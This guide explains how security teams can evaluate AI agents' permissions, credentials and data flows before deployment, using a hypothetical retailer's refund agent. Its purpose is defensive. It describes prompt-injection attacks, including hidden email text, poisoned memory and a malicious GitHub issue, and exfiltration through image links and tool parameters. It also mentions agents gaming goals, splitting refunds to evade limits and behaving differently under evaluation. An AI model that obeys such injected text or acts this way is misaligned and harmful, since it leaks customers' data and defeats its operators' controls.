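# What security teams need to know to evaluate AI agents before deployment

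## What an AI agent is, and what a security team must decide about it

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools to reach a goal. A chatbot returns text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, but an agent can change a record, pay out money or write to a stranger on its own, often with nobody watching each step. Before an agent gets access to live records, the security team usually has to judge whether the organisation can accept what it might do.

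The word "agent" is little help in that judgement. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition, even among the leading companies. OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic reserves the word for systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Lassiter and Bent point out that people use "agent" for a program that calls a tool, a program that pursues an objective over many steps and a program that adapts over time, although each needs different tests. A security team therefore does better to ignore the label and examine the product's parts.

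### One case, from email to refund

A hypothetical retailer wants an agent to answer its customer support email. The agent would handle 10,000 cases a month. It would read customers' emails and order records, issue refunds of up to $200 and send email. One customer writes that her kettle arrived cracked, gives the order number and asks for her $64 back.

Her email first reaches the scaffold, the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory and carries out its tool calls. (Security agencies often call this the "harness".) The scaffold puts together one long text, starting with the retailer's instructions, including the refund policy. It then adds descriptions of three tools, which are functions the agent can call to look up an order, issue a refund or send an email. Next it adds anything relevant from memory, the information it keeps from earlier cases, such as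 this customer's earlier refund in March. The email goes at the end.

The scaffold sends the whole text to the model. The model can only produce text and has no connection to the order database, so it writes a structured request to look up the order. The scaffold recognises the request and runs the look-up with the agent's credentials, the keys or tokens that the order system accepts as proof of identity. It adds the result (one kettle, $64, delivered on Tuesday) to the text and calls the model again. The model then requests a refund of $64, and the scaffold passes the request to the payment system, which pays it. On the third call, the model drafts an apology and requests the email tool. On the fourth, it reports that the case is finished. The run has taken four model calls and three tool calls. The trace is the full record of the run, including the inputs, the model's outputs, the tool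 calls and their results.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies, lists much the same parts: a language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows, plus the privileges that let the system act. It matters a good deal to a security team which part contains a rule. If the $200 limit exists only in the instructions, the model will probably follow it most of the time, but if the payment system rejects larger amounts, the limit holds whatever text the model produces.

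High volume also makes small error rates matter. If the agent mishandles 1% of cases, it mishandles 100 customers' cases a month. If each error is a wrongful refund at the limit, the retailer loses $20,000 a month. The most it could lose is $2 million a month, if the agent issues the maximum refund in every case and the payment system allows only one refund per case.

### Why an ordinary software review falls short

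Reviewers can't count on an agent to do the same thing twice when it gets the same input, as they usually can with ordinary business software. An agent might respond to a complaint about a cracked kettle with a refund on Monday, then respond to the same complaint with a request for a photograph on Tuesday. A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, and the software around it usually chooses at random according to those probabilities. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that agents may take different actions on prompts that appear identical, and they name two causes besides this randomness: differences in the surrounding text that the model receives, and changes in the environment.

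Trying a feature once and ticking it off can miss an agent's intermittent failures. Suppose the agent gets a certain kind of complaint wrong in one run out of twenty. A tester who tries it once has a 95% chance of seeing a correct result, and even ten tries have about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of all coming out right.

A harder problem is that the retailer's policy and the customer's email reach the model in a single long text, and the model has to work out from the wording and layout which parts to obey. A well-built database application keeps commands separate from the values users type in, so a customer's surname cannot become an instruction to delete a table. The scaffold has no equally firm way to separate instructions from data for a language model. An attacker can exploit this through indirect prompt injection, also called agent hijacking, which hides instructions in content the agent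 reads. For example, someone might send the retailer an ordinary complaint with an extra paragraph, in white letters on a white background, that tells the agent to look up another customer's order and email that customer's address to the sender. The attacker needs only the public support email address, not a password or access to the retailer's network.

In a similar example from the joint guidance, a phishing email causes an agent that monitors a mailbox to download malware. The agencies add that any outside source that adds information to the model's input, such as web search, allows the same attack. The retailer's order records would be one such source if customers can type delivery notes into them. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reports the Australian directorate's position that developers have no complete remedy.

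A reviewer can, at least in principle, read conventional code and list the paths through it. The support agent's paths can't be listed this way, because the model picks each step after seeing the result of the last. With only three tools, a run of ten tool calls can follow 59,049 (3^10) different sequences, even before counting the different amounts, addresses and order numbers that go into each call. Most of these sequences are senseless and will never occur, but the reviewer can't tell beforehand which of the odd ones will. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* treats the ability to revise plans along the way as part of what makes agents useful, and that ability is hard to have without some unexpected behavior. For example, if a customer asks for $350 back and the payment system rejects the amount, the agent might issue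 refunds of $200 and $150, each within the limit.

Agents still need the ordinary security review, because the scaffold is software, its credentials are stored on a server, and its requests cross a network. A badly stored key makes an agent insecure however well its model behaves. The agencies therefore advise organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline.

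### The model and the deployed system

Companies that build language models test them before release and publish results. Those results help in evaluating a product that uses the model, since a model that follows fewer hidden instructions is a better component. But they aren't enough to evaluate the whole product, because the developer tested the model with its own instructions and tools, without the retailer's refund policy, order database or payment system key.

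In a later update on harnesses, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) stressed that capability comes from the whole engineered system, not the model alone. It cited benchmark results in which a well-built harness affected performance as much as the model inside it, and concluded that mid-tier models in a capable harness can match top-tier ones. Those results concern finding vulnerabilities in software, so they do not show how large the effect would be in customer support. But they make it unsafe to assume that a model tested in one scaffold would score the same in another.

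The consequences of an error also depend on the deployment. Suppose two retailers use the same model. At one, it drafts replies for an employee to send; at the other, it pays refunds on its own. The same malicious email could produce the same output at both. An attentive employee at the first retailer would delete a strange draft, but at the second the agent would already have paid the refund.

The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for developers of advanced models, divides the work along similar lines. Model developers should assess general risks and keep working on defences against prompt injection. Organisations that deploy agents can isolate them, restrict their access, check inputs and outputs and watch for anomalies. The forum's members benefit from leaving much of the burden with their customers,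 so one might discount this division somewhat. However, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which has no such stake, gave compatible advice in August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the centre told organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework, because these can fail or attackers can get around them. The retailer has to evaluate its own agent, with the tools, credentials and kinds of data it will have in use.

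### The joint guidance of May 2026

The joint guidance already mentioned is the fullest official statement on the subject so far. It comes from six agencies in five countries: the Australian Signals Directorate, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and National Security Agency, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They published it on 1 May 2026, according to NCSC-NZ's page for the document, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026). The agencies sort the risks into five categories, and the table adds invented examples involving the retailer.

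| Risk category | What the agencies include in it | A possible case at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | More access than the task needs; stolen or shared credentials | The key for refunds also lets the agent change customers' bank details |
| Design and configuration | Permission checks only at start-up; weak separation between systems | Staff withdraw a permission at noon, but the agent goes on using the morning's approval |
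| Behaviour | Shortcuts that defeat the purpose of a goal; deception; manipulation by attackers | The agent has a target for quick closure and refunds every complaint |
| Structural | Faults that spread between connected agents, tools and outside components | The order look-up returns wrong prices, and the agent refunds them |
| Accountability | Opaque decisions; logs too large or too scattered to follow | Nobody can establish why one customer received two refunds |

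In one of the agencies' scenarios, which is close to the retailer's plan, an organisation deploys an agent that sorts support tickets and calls internal tools for account information. It adds a scheduling component from another company without thoroughly reviewing the component's privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component. The agent keeps using stored authorisation decisions, so the attacker can reach account functions that should have required a fresh check for each request. Because the organisation has not separated its agents properly, the attacker then moves on to the ones that handle billing and refunds. The attack can succeed without any mistake by the language model, so a team that tested only the model's answers would have missed it.

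The scenarios are hypothetical, though, and the agencies give no figures for how often they occur. The categories also overlap. Third-party components, for example, appear under both design and structure. The categories seem more useful for checking that an evaluation has left nothing out than for ranking dangers.

The agencies say organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and should never grant them broad or unrestricted access. They set no threshold for "low-risk" or "non-sensitive". The support agent reads names, addresses and purchases and pays out money, so a literal reading would probably rule it out. But the same document also gives advice on human approval for high-impact actions, which would have little purpose if agents were never in a position to take them. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave gentler advice on 24 July, encouraging organisations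 to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges. The more workable reading seems to be that the retailer should first narrow the task until it is low-risk, and only then consider widening it.

This caution is needed because many methods for evaluating the security of agents are still evolving, according to the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors. Small changes in wording can alter a result, results vary between scenarios, and tests only partly reflect real conditions. Agents may also behave differently during evaluation. The agencies conclude that these gaps can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". Until methods mature, they advise organisations to expect agents to behave unexpectedly and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

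Even with that view, the agencies recommend adversarial testing before deployment and continuous evaluation after it. Testing can uncover faults and give a rough idea of how common they are, but it can't prove that no serious fault remains. The case for approval therefore has to rest partly on limits that hold even when the agent misbehaves.

### Four questions and three decisions

To decide whether to deploy the support agent, a security team needs to know what the agent may do, what data it can reach, how reliably it works and how it fails.

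An agent's effective permissions are what its credentials and tools let it do in practice, whatever its documentation says. For example, the vendor may describe a tool that refunds the current customer's order, while the key behind it can refund any order in the system. The question about data covers everything the agent can read and every channel through which it could send that information out. For the retailer, those channels include replies to customers.

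Reliability means how often the agent handles a case correctly, and whether it does so again when given the same case. An agent that is right in 99% of cases might spread its errors across all kinds of complaint, or it might get every damaged-goods claim from one region wrong. The average doesn't show which, so the team also needs to know the agent's failure modes, which are the distinct ways it goes wrong, with the cause and effect of each. A late reply and a payment to a fraudster may count equally in an error rate, but they need different controls.

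The answers affect one another, so a team can't rely on a single pass mark. At an error rate of 1%, with one wrongful refund per error, the retailer could lose up to $20,000 a month under the $200 limit. A $50 limit would cut that to $5,000 without any improvement in the model.

With these answers, the team can approve the agent as proposed, approve it with limits, or refuse it. Approving it as proposed means accepting its blast radius, the harm it can still cause after all enforced controls have acted. Limits reduce that harm before the team accepts it. For example, the retailer might let the agent pay refunds up to $50 and send larger ones to an employee, which would take staff time and slow service for those customers. It might also withhold the refund tool for the first months and have the agent only draft replies.

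Refusing to deploy an agent makes sense when the remaining harm is too great and no practical limit reduces it enough, or when the team cannot get the access it needs to find out. The retailer could still refund cheap damaged goods without a language model, using a web form with fixed rules. The agencies recommend considering the full range of solutions for repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes.

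## Checking what the agent is permitted to do

An agent's permissions limit the harm it can cause. A fraudster cannot trick an agent into changing a bank account if the agent has no means of doing so. To find that limit, a security team has to work from the tools and credentials themselves. The team lists them, finds out whose authority each call uses, compares the declared permissions with the effective ones, and attempts calls that should fail. Finally, it withdraws the agent's access and checks that the access no longer works.

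The standard throughout is least privilege, the principle that a person or program should have only the access its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors add that this access should end when the task does. The retailer's agent should therefore be able to read the order in question, refund it up to $200 and answer the customer only while the case is open.

The principle of least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to ordinary software. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege when an agent's required actions "might not be fully predictable". They leave the question open for public comment. One workable answer is to grant only the permissions the planned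 cases need and have a person decide on each later addition. Some legitimate cases will fail at first, which is a real drawback but usually a smaller one than leaving the agent with a permission it never needed.

### Listing the tools and credentials

The vendor's list of tools is only a start, because it may omit a function the vendor considers minor. The scaffold's configuration contains the tool descriptions the model receives. The order database, payment system and mail server also have their own lists of accounts and keys, which may include a key that the vendor's papers omit.

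NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agents and identity, warns that organisations often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that an agent may find an abandoned credential and use it to widen its access. The evaluator should therefore search for credentials in everything the agent's process can read on its server, including anything left over from the pilot.

For each tool, the evaluator records the system it acts on, the credential behind it, its owner and its expected effect. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security leaders, recommends recording the last two. OpenAI sells agents and so has an interest in showing that controls can make them acceptable, but this part of its advice is ordinary record-keeping. At the retailer, the finished list might look like this:

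| Tool or credential | What the vendor declares | What the credential allows | A call that should fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order look-up | Finds the current customer's order | Reads every customer's orders | Look up a different customer's order |
| Refund | Refunds the current order, up to $200 | Refunds any order up to $200 and changes bank details | Change the bank details on a test account |
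| Email | Replies to the customer | Sends to any address from any company mailbox | Write to an outside address from the finance mailbox |
| Password in an old configuration file | Nothing | Reads and changes the whole order database | Log in with the password |

### Finding whose authority each call uses

When a refund request arrives, the payment system uses the attached credential to decide whether to allow it. That credential may belong to the agent alone, to a service account that several programs share, or to a person who has delegated rights to the agent.

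A shared account is easy to set up but hard to secure. Suppose the agent uses the same account as the returns website and the warehouse software. The account must have every right that any of these programs needs, so the agent gets the warehouse software's rights too. The payment log shows all three under the same name. If the agent goes wrong, staff can't cut off its access without also stopping customer returns.

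The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors want each agent to have a distinct identity with its own cryptographic keys. They warn that attackers steal keys that organisations leave unchanged, share between agents or protect poorly. An attacker who uses a stolen key to pose as a trusted agent is hard to spot, because detection software looks for unusual behaviour.

If an agent uses an employee's login, the logs attribute the agent's actions to the employee. NIST reports that people commonly give agents both their personal and work credentials. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, rules out sharing logins this way. He says every agent should have its own identity. An agent that does a job for the business should run under that identity, with rights fitted to the job. When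 an agent does a task for one person, each request should also carry the identity of the person who asked, so that the logs show both.

Thakker's example of the first kind is an agent that sorts support tickets. It can read the queue but change only labels and routing. The retailer's agent also works for the business, so it should have its own identity too. But it needs tighter limits because it can pay out money.

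### Why an agent acting for a user needs the rights of both

Suppose the retailer later lets shop employees use the agent through a chat window. An employee in Denver is allowed to see the Denver shop's orders and change its prices. The agent is allowed to see all orders and issue refunds, but not to change prices.

If the system checked only the agent's rights, the employee could use the agent to look up orders from every other shop. If it checked only the employee's rights, hidden instructions in a customer's email could make the agent change prices while working for that employee. The safe rule is to allow only actions that both the agent and the employee are permitted to take, which here means looking up Denver orders.

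The first of these failures is a confused deputy problem, in which a program with broad rights uses them for someone who lacks them. In a hypothetical example from the joint guidance, an agent that installs software patches can write to every part of the file system. An insider who is not in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, and nothing checks whether the insider is allowed to delete them.

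The Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors describe a scenario in which an agent manages purchasing. To save effort, its owner gives it broad access to finance, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in its workflow, inherits the agent's rights, alters contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action. The agencies call the gradual accumulation of excess rights "scope creep". One of their examples is a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

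Customers who write to the retailer have no account on its internal systems, and a sender's address is easy to forge, so the agent can't just take on a customer's rights. The scaffold can approximate this by matching the order number and email address against the retailer's records, then fixing the customer number for the rest of the case. If the look-up tool takes that number from the case record, the model can't supply a different one.

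### Reading the credential: scopes and lifetimes

Many business systems control access with OAuth 2.0, a standard for issuing tokens that grant limited access. A token usually lists scopes, which are named permissions such as "read orders" or "issue refunds". A payment system, for example, should check the token on every call and refuse any request outside its scopes. An evaluator can often decode a token and read its scopes, which is a quick way to find any that the vendor's documentation leaves out.

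Scopes are often too coarse for an agent, such as an "issue refunds" scope that doesn't specify an amount or order number. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension developed because of this weakness, which lets a program request much more specific permission. For the cracked kettle, that could be permission to issue one refund of up to $64 on one order. If the retailer's payment system doesn't support the extension, it needs its own rules on amounts and orders.

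A credential's lifetime matters because most tokens work for whoever holds them. A thief can use a copied permanent credential until somebody notices, but a ten-minute token for ten minutes at most. NIST also recommends tying tokens to a cryptographic key, so that a thief would need the key as well.

Thakker also recommends checking whether an agent with a short-lived token has a refresh token, which it can exchange for new ones. That makes the refresh token "a long-lived secret by another name". He prefers a proxy, a separate program that attaches the credential when the agent makes a call, so the agent never holds it. But he told Help Net Security that a proxy which attaches credentials to any request becomes a confused deputy itself. The proxy needs its own list of permitted destinations and a way to tell one agent from another.

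### Attempting forbidden calls

The evaluator can predict the agent's effective permissions from its tokens and account settings, but the prediction can be wrong. The agent's account might belong to a "support staff" group that gained the right to edit bank details years ago, or the payment system might accept a token without checking its scopes. The evaluator checks the prediction by making the calls, ideally in a copy of the live systems with the same access rules and invented customers.

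An evaluator can test the $200 refund limit by sending a $350 request directly to the payment system with the agent's own credential. This is a better test than asking the agent for the refund, because if the model declines, that shows only how it responded once to one wording. If the payment system refuses the request, the limit is enforced outside the model, so an email that persuades the model can't override it. The evaluator should also confirm from the payment records that no money moved, since an error message can follow a completed payment.

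The test needs a control. Before trying the forbidden calls, the evaluator sends an allowed $64 refund with the same credential and confirms that it works. Otherwise, a mistyped key would produce a perfect row of refusals. It also makes sense to test just beyond each limit and around it. For the refund tool, the evaluator might try:

- $200.01, and 200 units of a stronger currency
- a second refund on the same order, sent after the first and then at the same moment
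- a refund on another customer's order
- a refund to a card that did not pay for the order

The simultaneous requests matter because a payment system may check both before it records either. Except when checking for such timing faults, these tests need far fewer repetitions than tests of the model, because a fixed rule normally produces the same result for the same request.

The evaluator should then repeat some calls through the whole agent and use the trace to see whether the model, the scaffold or the payment system stopped each one. A block by the scaffold is useful, but it stops only calls that pass through the scaffold. OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, which for refunds means the payment system.

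A call can be within every technical limit and still fall outside the agent's task. In OpenAI's example, an agent that processes invoices pays to renew a subscription that is about to lapse. The supplier and amount are permitted, but nobody authorised the agent to enter a new contract. The retailer's equivalent would be a $40 goodwill refund to a customer who only asked about opening hours. The payment system could prevent many such refunds by requiring an open complaint about the order, though it could not verify that the complaint was true.

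### Testing revocation

If the agent starts paying fraudsters, staff need to stop it and revoke its access. OpenAI treats these as separate operations. After staff end a run, a token may still be valid in another service. Work already under way may also continue after they revoke a credential.

The evaluator shuts down the scaffold and tries the agent's last token from another machine to see whether the token still works. In a separate test, the evaluator starts a long run of test refunds, revokes the agent's credential halfway through and notes when the last refund succeeds. If refunds continue for 40 minutes after the revocation, the likely causes are a token that has not expired, a refresh token or a saved approval. The evaluator also checks for refunds and emails still waiting in a queue, because another program may send them after the agent has stopped.

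Isolating one machine may not stop an agent with access to several connected services from causing further harm. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* covers a May 2026 NIST workshop, attended by more than 400 people, where this problem was discussed. The resulting report lists credential revocation among the areas that need more attention. A retailer that has timed how long its own revocation takes has better evidence than a vendor's assurance that revocation is immediate.

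### Vetting third-party tools and MCP servers

A tool from another company brings that company's code and updates into the agent. Agents get many of these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to discover and use outside tools and data. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server. According to Booth and colleagues, MCP mainly uses OAuth for authorisation. OAuth can control whether the agent may call a tool, but it doesn't verify that the tool works as described.

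Suppose the retailer wants to add a parcel company's MCP server so that the agent can track deliveries. The evaluator first lists every tool the server offers and finds that some can also redirect parcels and cancel shipments. The retailer should enable only tracking. OpenAI's guide also distinguishes approving a familiar service from approving every action it offers.

The evaluator then checks who publishes the server, because the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors warn that attackers publish malicious tools under names close to legitimate ones. They recommend an approved list of tools and versions, along with an inventory of the software components inside each product. The evaluator also reads the tool descriptions closely, because a model chooses tools partly by their descriptions, and the agencies note that it more often picks tools with persuasive ones. Tools can also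 return instructions along with their results, which allows prompt injection and needs separate tests.

Approval covers only the version the evaluator examined. An update might give a read-only server a tool that changes records, so OpenAI advises blocking new actions until the owner has reviewed them. The retailer could save the approved list of tools and descriptions, compare it with the current list each day and block anything new or changed. This won't catch code that changes while its description stays the same, which is a reason to keep the server on the approved version where the supplier allows it.

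The server's own access needs the same scrutiny. If the server passes the retailer's token on to other services, an attacker could steal the token from any of them. NIST notes that MCP lets an agent ask people for more information during a task, which could also lead them to reveal passwords. The protocol includes a warning against using this feature for sensitive information.

Tools that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. For instance, an agent that can both read customer records and send outside email could leak those records. The retailer's original three tools form only 3 pairs, but adding 12 more from outside servers would bring the total to 105. Few teams could test every pair thoroughly, which is a good practical reason to enable fewer tools.

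### Reach, blast radius and the sum at risk

After testing the agent's permissions, the team can estimate what those permissions put at risk. OpenAI distinguishes three measures of this. An agent's reach, or "reachable surface", is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can contact. Its maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome it can produce before somebody or something else must make an independent decision. Its blast radius is the harm that remains after enforced controls.

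These definitions are useful despite OpenAI's interest in selling agents, because they don't depend on the model behaving well. At the retailer, the refund tool's reach includes every order that its credential can refund. The maximum completed effect can exceed the $200 limit on a single refund. If the agent can issue one refund after another without approval, the team should count their total value.

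Without a cap on the total, that series could reach the full $2 million a month. If the payment system allows only 50 refunds an hour and staff stop the agent within half an hour of the first bad refund, the loss is limited to 50 × 0.5 × $200 = $5,000.

That figure assumes that the payment system spaces refunds evenly, at one every 72 seconds, so the evaluator has to check how the system enforces the limit. If it just counts to 50 and then stops, an attacker could take all 50 refunds in the first minute, for $10,000. If the count also resets on the hour, the attacker could take 50 refunds at 10:59 and another 50 at 11:00, for $20,000. A minimum gap between refunds would prevent both.

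The half hour must also include the time to notice the problem and the time for revocation to take effect. If a token stays valid for another hour after it is revoked, the agent can make 50 more refunds, and the loss rises from $5,000 to $15,000.

A rate limit also does little to stop someone who steals slowly. Spread over a 30-day month, 10,000 cases come to about 14 an hour, so the agent could wrongly refund every one of them without reaching the limit of 50. The retailer therefore needs a cap on the total amount refunded as well. If it normally pays 2,000 refunds a month averaging $50, it spends about $3,300 a day. A daily cap of $5,000 would leave some room for busy days and limit refunds to $150,000 a month, even if nobody noticed anything wrong.

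These sums cover only refunds. They don't count an email that discloses a customer's address, and nobody can recall that email once it is sent, so the team needs to assess separately what data the agent can disclose.

### NIST's unfinished work on agent identity

Security teams cannot yet rely on a certificate of compliance for part of this checking, because the standards are not ready. The February 2026 concept paper proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. The first phase would cover agents inside organisations but not those from untrusted outside sources, such as a customer's personal agent that writes to the retailer.

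Comments closed on 2 April. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference session on 10 November, reports more than 600 formal responses. One likely reason for the interest is that users and agents expect finer control than current identity systems can deliver, a gap that the OpenID Foundation (2026), an identity standards body, described in its reply to a NIST request.

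In September, NIST (2026) finalised general guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) followed on 27 October with ten principles specific to agents. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, an agent should have its own accountable identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. Its permissions should be kept separate from its decisions about what to try. NIST says no single measure is enough to solve the confused deputy problem, so an organisation needs proper delegation, least privilege, rules held apart from the agent and deterministic access decisions.

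NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles. It has not yet published its practice guide, which will include worked examples from its laboratory. A vendor can reasonably say that its agent uses OAuth or follows the principles, but that claim doesn't show whether the retailer's payment system will reject a $350 refund.

### What the evaluator must be able to demonstrate

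The evaluator should be able to pick any refund from the test records and show which agent made it, for which case, with which credential and under which rule. If the agent acted for an employee, the record should also name the employee, and the evaluator should be able to show that the same request fails when either one lacks permission.

For each important limit, the evaluator needs to show, using the agent's own credential, that an allowed call succeeds and that the receiving system refuses a forbidden one. For revocation, the evaluator needs to measure the time between the order to stop and the agent's last successful action. The loss estimate should use that time and state its assumptions clearly enough for the finance department to repeat the calculation.

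When a vendor won't provide the access these tests require, the evaluator should calculate the blast radius as if any limit that nobody could test did not exist. If the retailer cannot confirm the hourly limit on refunds or any cap on the total, the evaluator should report a blast radius of $2 million a month to the person approving the agent.

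## Checking what data the agent can read and where it can send it

An agent that can both read orders and send email could disclose customers' details, so checking its permissions one at a time isn't enough. The evaluator also has to trace the data from every place the agent reads to every place a copy can end up.

OpenAI's security guide describes a similar agent, which summarises customer cases and drafts replies for a person to approve. That person decides whether each reply is sent, but the agent has already read the sensitive records by then, and the data may leave by another permitted route. OpenAI therefore advises limiting both what the agent can read and where it can send data.

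### Drawing the data map

The quickest way to draw a data map is to follow one case through its trace and list every place that receives a copy of any data. In the cracked kettle case, the customer's address starts in the order database. The look-up tool copies it into the model's context, which is the whole text that the scaffold sends to the model. Because the scaffold sends that text again with every call, the model provider receives the customer's email four times and her address three times. At 10,000 cases a month, the provider receives 40,000 requests that contain personal data.

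| Place | What it holds in the kettle case | What the evaluator needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | The email, order records, refund policy | Which other records the agent can read |
| Model's context | All of the above and every tool result | Whether tools return more than the case needs |
| Memory | A note of the customer's refund in March | Whether another customer's case can bring it up |
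| The retailer's logs | The full trace | Who can read it, and for how long |
| Model provider | Every request and response | What the provider stores, and when it deletes it |
| Outward channels | The reply, and anything sent to outside tools | Who chooses the destination and the content |

Tools often put more data into the model's context than the case needs. If the look-up tool returns the whole customer record, the model receives the customer's phone number and date of birth when it only needs to refund a kettle. The retailer can have the tool return only the item, price and delivery date. Then no email can cause the model to reveal a phone number from that tool, because the tool doesn't return one.

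Memory carries data from one case into another. The note about the March refund is useful when the same customer writes again, but it leaks that customer's data if the agent retrieves it for someone else with a similar complaint. Memory can also carry hidden instructions. *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) describes how a poisoned attachment can steer a chat assistant's reply the next day, with no visible sign. The retailer can reduce both risks by having the scaffold fetch only the current customer's notes, and by storing dates and amounts instead of free text.

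Logs are harder to trim because investigators need them. OpenAI recommends keeping the references and decisions that a reviewer needs while minimising or redacting the content. For a refund, that might mean keeping the order number, the amount and the rule that allowed it, without the customer's email. But staff may then be unable to work out how a malicious email misled the model. A reasonable compromise is to keep full traces for 30 days, accessible to only a few people, and keep the short records for longer.

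### What the model provider keeps

The retailer can't search the provider's storage, so the evaluator has to rely on the contract, the documentation and the scaffold's settings. What the provider keeps, and for how long, depends partly on which features the scaffold uses. According to OpenAI's developer documentation in November 2026, the company keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. One of its main interfaces also stores responses for at least 30 days unless the developer turns this off. Saved conversations, uploaded files and vector stores (databases for searching documents by meaning) generally remain until the customer deletes them. If the agent sends data to another company's MCP server, that company's retention policy applies.

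With 30-day retention, the provider would hold about 10,000 of the retailer's cases at any time. If the scaffold used saved conversations and nobody deleted them, the total would reach 120,000 after a year.

Some customers can get zero data retention if OpenAI approves them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) defines this as keeping no prompts or responses after processing a request, apart from images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material. It doesn't cover saved conversations, files or vector stores, and it doesn't affect the retailer's own logs.

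Changing the model can also change how long data is kept. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* states that developers' data is normally deleted automatically within 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties and the enforcement of its usage policy, among others. But for its most capable models, Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum of 30 days, even when customers reach them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. If the retailer moved the support agent to Claude Fable 5.2, one of these models, the agent's data would be kept for at least 30 days, and zero data retention would normally be unavailable. Eligible customers can get a temporary exemption for "internal business applications", so the retailer would have to ask whether an agent that answers the public qualifies.

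Anthropic says it keeps data longer because some misuse shows up only across many requests. To address the same problem, OpenAI is testing automated systems that look for patterns in content that stays on the customer's own storage. Anthropic now plans to offer customer-controlled storage too, although in August Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented the two companies as split on the issue. Because these policies are changing quickly, the evaluator should record the date, model and settings for every retention figure.

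### Links, images and tool parameters

Email is the obvious way for an agent to send data out, but there are usually others. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) counts any tool that can make a web request, load an image or offer a link to click as a way to send data out.

An image in an agent's reply can leak data without anyone noticing. Suppose the image is stored on an attacker's server, and the model has added the customer's postcode to the end of the image's web address. When the customer's mail program loads the image, it sends the postcode to the attacker's server as part of that address. A link can leak data the same way, but only if somebody clicks it.

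Tool parameters, the values the model fills in when it calls a tool, can also send data out, and they are easier to miss. A parcel-tracking tool only reads information, but the agent has to send it something to look up. If that field accepts free text, the model could put a customer's whole complaint in it, and the parcel company would receive it. A field that accepts only a 12-digit tracking number can carry far less. The refund tool may also have a note field that appears on the recipient's card statement, which could send out a small amount of data.

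### Search and loosely shared files

Suppose the retailer also lets the agent search the company's shared drive for help articles. Someone in customer service once saved a spreadsheet of complaints there, with names and phone numbers, and gave every employee access for convenience. The file has done no harm for three years because hardly anyone knows it exists. But the search tool finds files by their content, so a question about cracked kettles could bring up the spreadsheet as easily as the returns policy.

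If the access rights on documents are already wrong, an agent that searches them makes the mistake much easier to exploit. Neelou and colleagues warn that the agent "inherits every access-control mistake" in those documents, and they recommend correcting the mistakes before turning search on. They also caution that an office suite's rules on sharing and sensitivity labels don't automatically apply to the agent built into it.

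Loose permissions also let people add files. An attacker who gets a document into the index can get the agent to retrieve it whenever someone asks a related question. Neelou and colleagues found that even the best-defended workplace assistants check what users type but don't scan retrieved documents.

The evaluator should also check for outdated access rights, because a search index is a copy and may not reflect later changes to the original. A simple test is to give the agent access to a harmless file, withdraw that access, and search again immediately and the next day. The retailer could avoid most of this trouble by copying 60 approved help articles into a separate folder and indexing that instead of the shared drive. One person could then read every file the agent can find.

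### The lethal trifecta

An agent can leak private data to an attacker if it has access to that data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. The attacker puts instructions in the untrusted content, and the agent may follow them by collecting private data and sending it to the attacker.

An attacker needs the agent to have all three capabilities to steal the data. If the support agent reads malicious emails and private orders but can't send anything out, an attacker may confuse it but won't receive the data. If it reads malicious emails and can write to anyone but has no private data, there is nothing to steal. If it has private data and can send email but reads only text from trusted staff, an outsider has no way to give it instructions.

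A single tool, or several that each look safe alone, can let an agent read text written by an attacker, read private data and send that data out. Willison gives the example of GitHub's MCP server, which let an agent read public issue reports that anyone could write, open private code repositories and publish proposed changes. An attacker could plant instructions in a report telling the agent to publish private code in a proposed change.

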